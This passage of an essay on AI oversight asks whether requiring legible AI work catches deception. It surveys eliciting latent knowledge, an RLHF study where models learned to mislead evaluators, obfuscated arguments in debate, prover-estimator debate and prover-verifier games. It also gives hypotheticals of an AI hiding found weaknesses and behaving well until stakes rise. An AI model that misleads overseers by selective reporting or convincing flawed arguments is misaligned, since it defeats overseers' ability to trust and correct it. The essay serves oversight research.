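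In philosophy, people can't judge how often a system has been right without first agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions is weak. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, described philosophy in 2019 as an interminable debate, in which people can always find new arguments and never know whether they have finished. If that is right, a system's record in philosophy could look excellent for fifty years and then collapse when somebody thought of a new objection.

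Overseers could instead test a model on questions that people once found confusing but have since settled. For example, they might train it only on texts from before 1800 and see whether it could repair the reasoning in calculus. A model that repeatedly succeeded on such questions would deserve some trust on open ones. But the settled questions mostly ended up in mathematics or science, so success on them would be weaker evidence that the model can be trusted on questions in ethics, where people may never agree.

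Conceptual alignment research is somewhat better placed than philosophy because it is closely related to a field with experiments. Carlsmith hopes that people can safely automate the experimental part of alignment research first, then use the results to judge whether AI systems are doing the conceptual part honestly and well. Better tools for looking inside models might show, for example, that a system had proposed a definition of "safe" for the reasons it gave. A person would still have to read the definition and realize that a system could meet it while hiding harmful actions.

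## Whether a demand for legibility catches deception

A legibility requirement is a rule that overseers accept an AI system's work only if they can follow and check the case for it. Its main attraction is that a careful reader might spot a bad definition of "safe" that a proof checker would accept. The argument that such a rule catches deception goes as follows.

- A deceptive contribution depends on something hidden, which is either a flaw in the case or an aim that overseers would object to.
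- A complete explanation exposes whatever the contribution depends on.
- Overseers who follow the explanation will notice what it exposes.
- Overseers who insist on a complete explanation will therefore reject deceptive contributions.

The claim about noticing is a harder version of premise 4, that anyone who works through the case for an idea can tell whether the case is good. Most bad arguments are bad by accident, but here the system or the process that trained it may have shaped the argument so that readers miss its flaws.

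### Misleading people with sound work

An AI system can deceive its overseers without making a flawed argument. Suppose they ask it to look for weaknesses in a safety method. It finds five but writes up only two, in papers that are clear and correct. Overseers who check every line will find nothing wrong, because the system deceived them by leaving out the other three weaknesses.

This matters less when a contribution can be checked on its own. A theorem with a sound proof is true whatever the system was trying to achieve by proving it. But overseers who plan to rely on the safety method need to know whether the list of weaknesses is complete. The statement "I found no others" comes with no proof that they could check, so they need the system to report what it knows.

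### Saying what is true and saying what people would believe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a model's knowledge "inaccessible" when, roughly, the model uses it but nobody has a reliable way to train the model to report it. For example, a model that predicts what a politician will say next may have to represent what the politician privately thinks. Researchers can check the predicted words against what the politician actually says, but they can't check the thoughts in a similar way.

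*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if it looks good. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond after a thief had taken it. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering.

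The researchers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
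|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video undetectably | no | no | yes |

People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers. Both get the same score, so the researchers can't use it to tell which one they have. If people make mistakes, the simulator does better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are wrong. A perfectly honest reporter would lose marks on those 100, while a perfect simulator would copy the mistakes and lose none.

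Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator instead. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they found counterexamples to the obvious methods. In one of these, a person tampers with the camera and supplies the true answers, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary viewer would score worse. Training might then produce a reporter that imitates a viewer who considers every trick a person could think of, but it would still miss any trick that relied on physics no person knew.

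Christiano and colleagues also consider teaching people the missing physics, and assume for the sake of argument that honest AI assistants explain as much as they can. They think people could still fail to understand something the model has learned, because a model may pick up a regularity in its training data much more easily than anyone could explain it. In their example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far more computation to train if it also had to explain why each protein folds as it does. A reporter could then give the answers that the best-informed people would give and still fail to mention the tampering.

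The diamond is also an easy case, because everyone understands the question and it has a definite answer. An overseer who asks why a new framework is right may get the system's actual reasons for favouring it, or whatever reasons the overseer would find convincing. Training on approval rewards both equally when overseers can judge the reasons well, and favours the convincing ones when they can't. A system can learn to give convincing reasons without any intention to deceive, and OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, whose argument differed from the one in its formal proof, may well be an innocent example.

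An explanation that differs from the system's actual reasoning is often harmless, because a sound argument for a framework doesn't have to retrace how the system reached it. The difference matters most when overseers have to trust the system's claim that something doesn't exist, such as a case in which its design would fail.

### Evaluators who approve more and catch less

Even a complete explanation helps overseers only if they notice its flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's training affects whether people notice such flaws. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In practice, the ratings usually come from a cheaper substitute, such as a second model that imitates people's ratings.

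In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the evaluators' verdicts on each model before and after training.

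| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong verdicts | Wrong work that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | imitated ratings of arguments like these | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | imitated ratings of chatbot answers in general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

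People can miss a larger share of a model's errors even when they miss fewer errors in total. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which people catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20. They catch 55% of all its errors and miss 90. If training removes 90 of the obvious errors and leaves the rest alone, people will catch only 29 of the remaining 110, or 26%, but they will miss only 81. In this experiment, however, the models were wrong about as often after training as before, and the researchers measured approval of wrong work on questions that the models got wrong both times, so the increase came from wrong answers becoming more convincing.

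Wen and colleagues found that after training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Models rewarded for being right misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding an imperfect stand-in for correctness.

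The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was little better than chance at catching wrong programs from their own model, but almost perfect at catching a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A tool that catches planted deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made hard to see.

These models were small by present standards, and the evaluators had minutes, whereas people judging a new framework might have months, which should help. But each question had a definite right answer, and the evaluators could look it up in a passage or run the program, which people judging a philosophical framework can't do.

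### Flaws that nobody can locate

Patience may not be enough, because an argument can contain a fatal error that neither its readers nor its opponents can find. Researchers encountered this problem in 2020 while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns one small claim that the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to read all of a huge argument.

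In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions. A debater defending the wrong answer could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration is that a test can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *p* is a prime other than 2, then 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 15, the power is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, tests of this general kind are quick, while finding the factors can be impractically slow.

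Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large composite number is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each range into smaller ones, and the honest debater still can't identify a false claim.

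To the judge, a debater defending a long, flawed argument looks much like an honest debater defending a long, correct one against an opponent who insists it contains a mistake. Every step in the correct argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the flawed one. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the argument could fail only when at least 100 of those steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would find a wrong step in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are fairly small, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

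Overseers could read all 1,000 steps and follow the whole argument, which meets the weaker sense of legibility, but still be unable to judge whether it holds. For example, "This number has no prime factor between these two limits" is easy to understand but very hard to check.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn that failing to find a factor means very little. They found no similar sign of dishonesty in the physics arguments. Honest physics arguments could also be long and fragile, partly because an expert's justified confidence may rest on concepts the judge lacks. If the expert has to argue without those concepts, the argument gets much longer, and a mistake in any of its many steps could invalidate it. Spelling out a new idea in old terms therefore also gives someone making a false argument more places to hide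 an error.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and judges whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong, by an amount that depends on how far off the estimate was.

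Suppose the prover's argument rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. Under the old rules, the opponent had to pick out the false claim and would usually fail. Under the new rules, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and add that they can't all be true. The prover now has to find fault with one of these estimates. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. One time in ten the claim will be false and it will lose 0.9. Its average gain is

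0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so hiding the flaw from everyone, itself included, earns the prover nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the full protocol. First, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with only somewhat more computing power than the prover that can limit the prover's average gain from dishonesty over many questions. Second, an honest prover can secure a known minimum payoff against any estimator, but only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is "stable".

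Stability limits how much small errors can add up. Suppose a review concludes that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies found that it did. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors cluster in the worst possible way. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors could be distributed so that exactly one step is always wrong, which would make the proof always fail.

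The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable for fuzzy human judgements, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise claims all being right. They suggest that debaters could verify the mathematical parts of a case with a proof checker such as Lean and debate the rest. That would suit much of empirical science, but many philosophical arguments are long chains of essential steps that nobody knows how to formalize.

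The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept one particular framework. It assumes that training leads the systems to near-optimal strategies, which real training may not do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what else developers would have to show, and lists good human input among its assumptions. If a person has to settle the last small claim, they still have to understand any new concept it uses.

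When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break arguments into parts. There is little evidence about how often such arguments arise in practice. Irving thinks later experiments on overseeing AI systems had too little statistical power to detect the problem, so the fact that they didn't find it shouldn't reassure anyone.

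### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to train a model to produce work that a weaker model can check, in the hope that people will find it easier to check too. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model without this requirement, rewarding it only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

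They then trained two models in turn. A small verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A larger prover then learned to write solutions in a "helpful" role and a "sneaky" role. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The table shows the rewards for a solution that scores 0.8 above its group's average, and for any solution that scores below average.

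| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful role rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing. After each round, the researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and trained a fresh verifier. Because of the sneaky role, this data included deliberate attempts to fool the verifier, which honest work alone would not provide.

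Over successive rounds, more of the helpful solutions were correct, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions went from having several blatant mistakes to having a single small one, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. A pilot study found that people became worse at catching these solutions, but it had design flaws, so this is weaker evidence than the results for the helpful solutions.

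Training a model to be checkable made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 percentage points, with the checkable model answering 60% of questions correctly and the model trained only to be right answering 80%. A developer who cared mainly about scores would have an obvious reason not to train for checkability.

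The method also needs an answer key, since the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Philosophy has no answer key for its most important questions. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions in many subjects with known answers would also do so in others, but they tested only one subject. They also found that a verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, while one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Overseers can't set the gap between themselves and an AI system the way the researchers set the gap between their two models.

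### Getting the accuracy back

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote up the solution. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver only for correctness and then leaving it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that it would convince a verifier. A sneaky version of the translator again provided wrong solutions for training the verifier.

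| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The solver with a translator lost almost none of its accuracy, but the comparison with the single model may overstate the translator's benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another major cause of its low score. They report that the translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but they ran no tests with people, so they don't show whether anyone could judge the solutions more accurately.

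They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which happened 99.8% of the time on test problems. This is a much weaker condition than giving the solver's actual grounds for the answer. Suppose the solver makes two mistakes that cancel out and arrives at the correct answer, 42. If the translator ignored the solver's reasoning and wrote a correct derivation of 42, the translation would still count as faithful by their definition.

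In school mathematics, it is fine for the translator to write a new derivation, because the derivation is a good reason to believe the answer. A new derivation is more concerning when overseers want to know why a system recommends a framework. The training rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier, and neither reward depends on whether it reports the solver's reasons. In that respect, the translator is closer to Christiano and colleagues' human simulator than to their direct translator. Separating solving from explaining recovers the lost accuracy, but overseers then no longer read the reasoning that produced the answer.

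### Raising the cost and keeping a record

A legibility requirement makes deception harder. A system that only has to announce a conclusion can mislead people with a single false sentence. If it also has to give its reasons, it needs an argument that survives questioning to mislead them. Barnes and Christiano added a rule to debate that makes such an argument harder to construct. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. A debater that was vague so it could settle the details later will probably contradict its copy.

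To measure roughly how hard deception was, Kirchner and colleagues trained new models solely to fool the verifiers, using three different kinds of reward. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. The researchers say their attacks were far from a complete test, but the results suggest that practice can make even a much weaker verifier considerably harder to fool.

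The requirement also produces a written argument that people can re-examine when they have better tools or more time. An earlier version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong because it misdefined stability. Because the argument was available to study, three of the paper's present authors were able to find the mistake and fix it. Similarly, people found the many errors in Masullo's draft proof because they could read it and translate it into Lean. If there is only a recommendation, later reviewers can study only how things turned out.

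Suppose each new review has a 20% chance of finding a hidden flaw. After ten independent reviews, the chance that someone has found it is about 89%. If all the reviewers share the same blind spot, that chance could stay close to 20%. The record also has to contain the real grounds for the work. Reviewers who return to a substitute explanation may find mistakes in it, but they won't learn what the system was relying on.

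Finding a flaw later is most useful if overseers can still reverse their decision. An institution that released a powerful system based on a bad definition of "safe" might be unable to undo the harm, and the record would then mainly help it judge the next system.

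## What real progress a demand for legibility turns away

Overseers who accept only work they can follow will accept some bad work that reads well and reject some good work that is too hard to follow. The second error is difficult to study because nobody finds out what a rejected idea would have led to. An invented example can at least show what the size of the loss depends on.

### A thousand proposals

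Suppose an institute receives 1,000 proposals from AI systems, of which 100 are sound, 800 contain honest mistakes and 100 are deceptive. Of the sound proposals, 80 are close to ideas the overseers already have and 20 are far from them. These figures are illustrative. Deceptive proposals pass review more often than honestly mistaken ones because they have been shaped to look right.

| Proposals | Number | Acceptance rate | Accepted | Not accepted |
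|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and near | 80 | 85% | 68 | 12 |
| Sound and far | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| Honest mistakes | 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 |
| Deceptive | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 | 850 |

The institute does fairly well by a simple count. It keeps 70 of the 100 sound ideas, and the sound share rises from 10% of what it receives to 47% of what it accepts. But if a far idea is worth ten near ones, the sound proposals it receives are worth 80 + 200 = 280 and the sound ones it accepts are worth 68 + 20 = 88, so it keeps only about 31% of the value.

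If overseers accept a fraction *n* of the near ideas and *f* of the far ones, the share that survives is

(80*n* + 200*f*) / 280.

A percentage point on *f* therefore counts for two and a half times as much as one on *n*, and *f* has far more room to rise. If overseers accepted every near idea, the share of value that survives would rise only to 36%. If they instead accepted half of the far ideas, it would rise to 60%. These figures assume that a far idea is worth ten near ones. If the two were worth the same, 70% of the value would survive, and if a far idea were worth a hundred near ones, 13% would.

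The mistaken and deceptive proposals don't appear in the formula, but they determine whether the institute should act on what it accepts. Suppose acting on an honest mistake does half as much harm as a near idea does good. The 40 accepted mistakes then cancel the value of 20 near ideas, which leaves the equivalent of 68. If acting on a deceptive proposal does more harm than 1.7 near ideas do good, the 40 accepted deceptions outweigh that remaining value, and the institute would have done better to accept nothing. Accepting everything would be worse still, because the 800 mistakes alone would cancel the value of 400 near ideas.

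A real batch of AI work looks much better than the one in the example. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has so far retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, because of a sign error. That is under 1%, compared with 80% honest mistakes in the example. This rate is only a minimum, since few people can have read the papers closely in that time, and OpenAI presumably chose what to release. Retractions also don't measure how often overseers accept far ideas, which the 31% figure depends on.

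One paper in the release does bear on it. It settled the best-known open problem in operator algebras, the question of whether certain infinite-dimensional algebras are all essentially the same. Three days after the release, the mathematician Yasuyuki Kawahigashi (2026) reported on his seminar's news page, *河東セミナーニュース*, a conversation with a specialist who had found the paper correct and was already writing a shorter version that would be easier for people to follow. The specialist also thought that the idea would solve related problems and that the field had been working in the wrong direction for 30 years.

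At least one specialist took only days to accept an idea very far from what experts expected, so a 10% acceptance rate looks too low for ideas like it. But that specialist evidently had the vocabulary to read the paper and only had to give up an expectation. The 20 far ideas in the example are meant to involve concepts that overseers would have to learn first. Human history provides better evidence about ideas of that kind.

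### Four ideas that met resistance

In 1934 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition of the functions that can be calculated by a step-by-step procedure. In his notation everything is a function, so the number 2, for instance, is the operation of doing something twice. Kurt Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He could follow it, but nothing in the notation showed that it covered every procedure a person might carry out. Church and Stephen Kleene then proved that the definition picked out the same functions as one Gödel had formulated himself, but Gödel still wasn't convinced that either was right.

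Alan Turing's 1936 paper convinced him. Turing started with a person calculating on squared paper, who can tell apart only a limited number of symbols, can be in only a limited number of states of mind and can see only a few squares at once. A very simple machine can copy each step such a person takes. These machines turned out to compute exactly the functions Church had already defined.

Church had therefore been right for two years before Gödel agreed. But if Gödel had accepted the definition in 1934, he would have been guessing, because the case for it was mostly that nobody had found a counterexample. Under a strong legibility requirement, where overseers have to judge whether the case holds, he would have had to withhold his agreement, as he did.

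The schoolteacher Hermann Grassmann waited longer. His book of 1844 contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra, including a way to multiply vectors. The product of the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is the area of the parallelogram they span, and similar products work in any number of dimensions. Grassmann derived all this from philosophical first principles, in terms he had mostly invented. August Möbius, who was working on related ideas, declined to review the book. When Grassmann applied for a university post, Ernst Kummer advised the ministry that Grassmann's work had good content in a deficient form. The publisher eventually pulped about 600 copies of the book.

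Grassmann rewrote the book in a more conventional style in 1862, and hardly anyone read that version either. He turned to Sanskrit, where scholars recognised his work much sooner. Mathematicians accepted his ideas after others had restated them, notably Hermann Hankel in 1867 and Giuseppe Peano in 1888, eleven years after Grassmann's death.

Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator, solved equations about electrical circuits by treating "take the rate of change" as if it were a number, *p*. Take a quantity *y* that starts at zero and obeys the rule that its rate of change plus *y* equals 1. Heaviside would write (*p* + 1)*y* = 1, divide, and expand the result as

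*y* = 1/*p* − 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ − …

Reading 1/*p* as "add up over time" turns this into *t* − *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 − …, which equals 1 − e⁻ᵗ, the right answer. The Royal Society published two parts of a long paper on such methods, then rejected the third in 1894 after the mathematician William Burnside advised against publishing it.

Burnside had a point. Numbers can be multiplied in either order, but the order of Heaviside's operations matters. Taking a quantity's rate of change and then adding it up over time doesn't fully recover the quantity, because the starting value is lost. Someone who trusted the algebra could go wrong without noticing. Engineers used the method anyway, since they could put an answer back into the equation and see whether it worked. Heaviside asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he didn't fully understand digestion. Mathematicians accepted the method after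 Thomas Bromwich and others justified it, starting in 1916.

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, got a hearing much faster. In January 1913 he sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge about a hundred results, almost all without proof. Hardy recognised some and proved a few others with effort. He could not understand a few, but decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan was in Cambridge within about a year. Other mathematicians went on proving his results for decades.

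Hardy accepted Ramanujan on the strength of the results he could check, without accepting everything in the letter. This turned out to be wise, because some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros. It does have them, and the Riemann hypothesis is about where they lie. The results Hardy had checked were good evidence for others of the same kind, but not for the claims about primes.

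### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Unlike these stories, Shinichi Mochizuki's is still unresolved. In August 2012 he posted papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, which we can call *d*, is usually bigger than *c*. For 3 + 5 = 8, *d* is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. One exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where *d* is only 6. The conjecture is that for any positive ε, however small, only finitely many sums have *c* greater than *d*¹⁺ᵋ.

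The papers rest on a theory that Mochizuki had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. Within three months O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Many did try, including leading specialists who spent a week on the theory in Oxford in December 2015. They came away with a few clues but no firm answers, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting*. In March 2018 Scholze and Stix, two of the best-placed critics, spent a week in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof" and that small changes wouldn't rescue the argument. Mochizuki and Hoshi disagreed, even about whether the problem was a gap.

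Mochizuki has illustrated the dispute with school algebra. Let *A* and *B* be positive numbers with *A* = 2*B*. The hard part of the theory supplies a theorem, −2*B* ≤ −2*A* + 1. Since 2*B* is *A*, this becomes −*A* ≤ −2*A* + 1, so *A* is at most 1, and the proof needs a limit of that sort. On his account, the critics treat *A* and *B* as the same number. That would make the argument fail, because *A* = *B* and *A* = 2*B* together make both zero. If he is right, the critics have simplified away the point of the theory, but they have found a gap in the proof if the papers never establish that there are two different things to compare.

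Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position. The proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure, and Joshi thinks Mochizuki never adequately showed that they exist. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly concluded that such versions can't exist.

A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021, but that did little to settle the matter. Since then a group in Japan has been preparing to check the theory in Lean. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that, as of 17 July 2026, the group was still suspending judgement on whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture. Many members can't see how one corollary follows from the theorem before it. They don't know whether this is a real gap or a sign that they haven't understood the theory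 deeply enough. The group's interim report (Project LANA, 2026) narrows the difficulty to whether two ways of constructing something agree.

So for 14 years the claim's illegibility has counted against it. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the proof works, and the experts who have studied it most closely disagree about that. The wait has also harmed people who never made the claim. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, mathematicians in anabelian geometry, the field the theory grew out of, are trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing their subject.

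### The ideas that history can't count

Estimating the acceptance rate for far ideas from cases like these would make it look much too high, because the record omits rejected ideas that nobody rediscovered. Suppose that, as in the example, first readers accept two of 20 far ideas and reject 18. Later generations rediscover three of the 18, and the other 15 are forgotten. A historian would find five sound ideas, two of which were accepted straight away, and would put the rate at 40% when it was really 10%.

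Stories of neglected genius also create a bias in the other direction, by suggesting that readers should have been more generous. People write biographies of Grassmann but not of the many amateurs who sent mathematicians worthless proofs in private notation, so anyone who collects these stories won't see how much rubbish a more generous reader would have had to accept.

Most of the sound ideas known to have been rejected were accepted later, which suggests that people can learn many ideas that are far from what they already understand. But this record, like the list of once-unthinkable ideas that undergraduates now learn, includes only ideas that people came to understand. If a sound idea had stayed beyond everyone, no one could have distinguished it from a mistake.

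### Slower progress or blind progress

Some people would say that the delays justify relaxing the rule. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that, for some discoveries, attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". It mentions experiments in which cooperating AI agents drifted from ordinary language towards codes of their own, and language models that do some of their reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. If machines can share ideas this way, explaining each one to people is extra work, and training a model to be checkable may also make it less accurate.

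The paper raises this as a provocation and then argues against it. A model that predicts without explaining is harder to supervise and to prove wrong. The paper quotes the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote that a theory of inputs and outputs alone has no "conceptual handles" for anyone to question. When such a model fails, its owners can only retrain it.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Because they understood the theory, they knew what they could question. Some looked for an unseen planet, and others tried changing the law of gravity. Einstein replaced the theory in 1915 and got the right figure. Engineers with a black-box predictor would have added the observations of Mercury to its training data, which would have removed the error without teaching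 anyone anything about gravity.

*The Industrialization of Research* warns that if this goes on for long, people might come to need AI systems to explain theories as well as produce them, with no obvious way out of that dependence.

The case for relaxing the rule also assumes that an idea is worth as much when nobody understands it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved with such formulas by studying the symmetries of the equations' solutions. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. On this view, much of a result's value is in the concepts that people take from it and use elsewhere.

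Suppose a far idea is worth ten near ones if people understand it and only two if they accept it without understanding it. An institute that accepted every sound idea, understood or not, would get 80 from the near ones, 20 from the two far ones it could understand and 36 from the other 18, or 136 in all. The legibility requirement still yields 88, so it now keeps 65% of the available value instead of 31%.

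This reply has a weakness, because machines can build on ideas that people don't understand, as Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof suggests. Galois is also a poor example for defending strict reviewers. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the French Academy that he had made every effort to understand Galois's memoir but couldn't judge whether it was correct, and the Academy rejected it. Galois died the next year, and the memoir first appeared in print in 1846.

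Poisson reported honestly and suggested that Galois publish a fuller account. But the Academy had no useful way to handle a memoir that was neither convincing nor refuted.

### Rules between yes and no

The simplest improvement is to hold such work instead of rejecting it. In the example, the institute turned away 850 proposals. Suppose it rejects only those in which a reviewer can point to a definite error. Suppose also that reviewers can do this for 90% of the 760 remaining mistakes, half of the 60 remaining deceptions and none of the sound proposals. The institute would then hold 136 proposals: 12 near ideas, 18 far ones, 76 mistakes and 30 deceptions. Together they contain 192 of the original 280 units of value, more than twice as much as the institute has accepted.

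Mathematicians already hold some results without accepting or rejecting them. ProofAtlas, a website on which AI agents work on open problems, labels some results "Lean formalization checked · acceptance review open". Project LANA's suspended judgement is another example. For this to work, reviewers have to tell a definite error from a gap in their own background, which is hardest when ideas are far from what they know. Somebody also has to review the held results later, or they are in effect rejected.

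Overseers could also use held work where little is at stake, as engineers used Heaviside's algebra. Suppose the institute acted on all 136 held proposals, and each mistake or deception did harm equal to half a near idea. It would gain 192 − 38 − 15 = 139 near ideas. If each deception did harm equal to ten near ideas, it would lose 146. The rule works well only when errors do little harm, so overseers have to know how much is at stake. The stakes can also rise gradually. A framework that people first use to choose small experiments may end up deciding which dangers anyone looks for. An AI system that wanted to mislead its overseers would have good reason to behave well until then.

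Explanation is slower but deals with the cause. Sendov's conjecture says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin in the complex plane, then the polynomial's slope is zero somewhere within distance 1 of each of them. For *x*² − 1, the zeros are 1 and −1, and the slope is zero at 0, which is exactly 1 from each. ProofAtlas lists a proof with Lean code that the writer Lech Mazur made public on 5 August 2026. *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (Tao, 2026), an exposition for other mathematicians, appeared a week later, whereas Grassmann took 18 years to rewrite his own book.

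Most results don't get Tao's attention. Klainerman complains that OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once with little about their main ideas, leaving mathematicians to check and explain them. O'Neil's principle that the claimant has to do the convincing suggests making whoever submits the work pay for the explanation. It would be better for someone else to write it, since an explanation can help bad work as well as good. If explanations got half of the 18 held far ideas accepted, the surviving value would rise from 31% to 64%. If they also got half of the 30 held deceptions accepted, the institute would accept 55 deceptions instead of 40.

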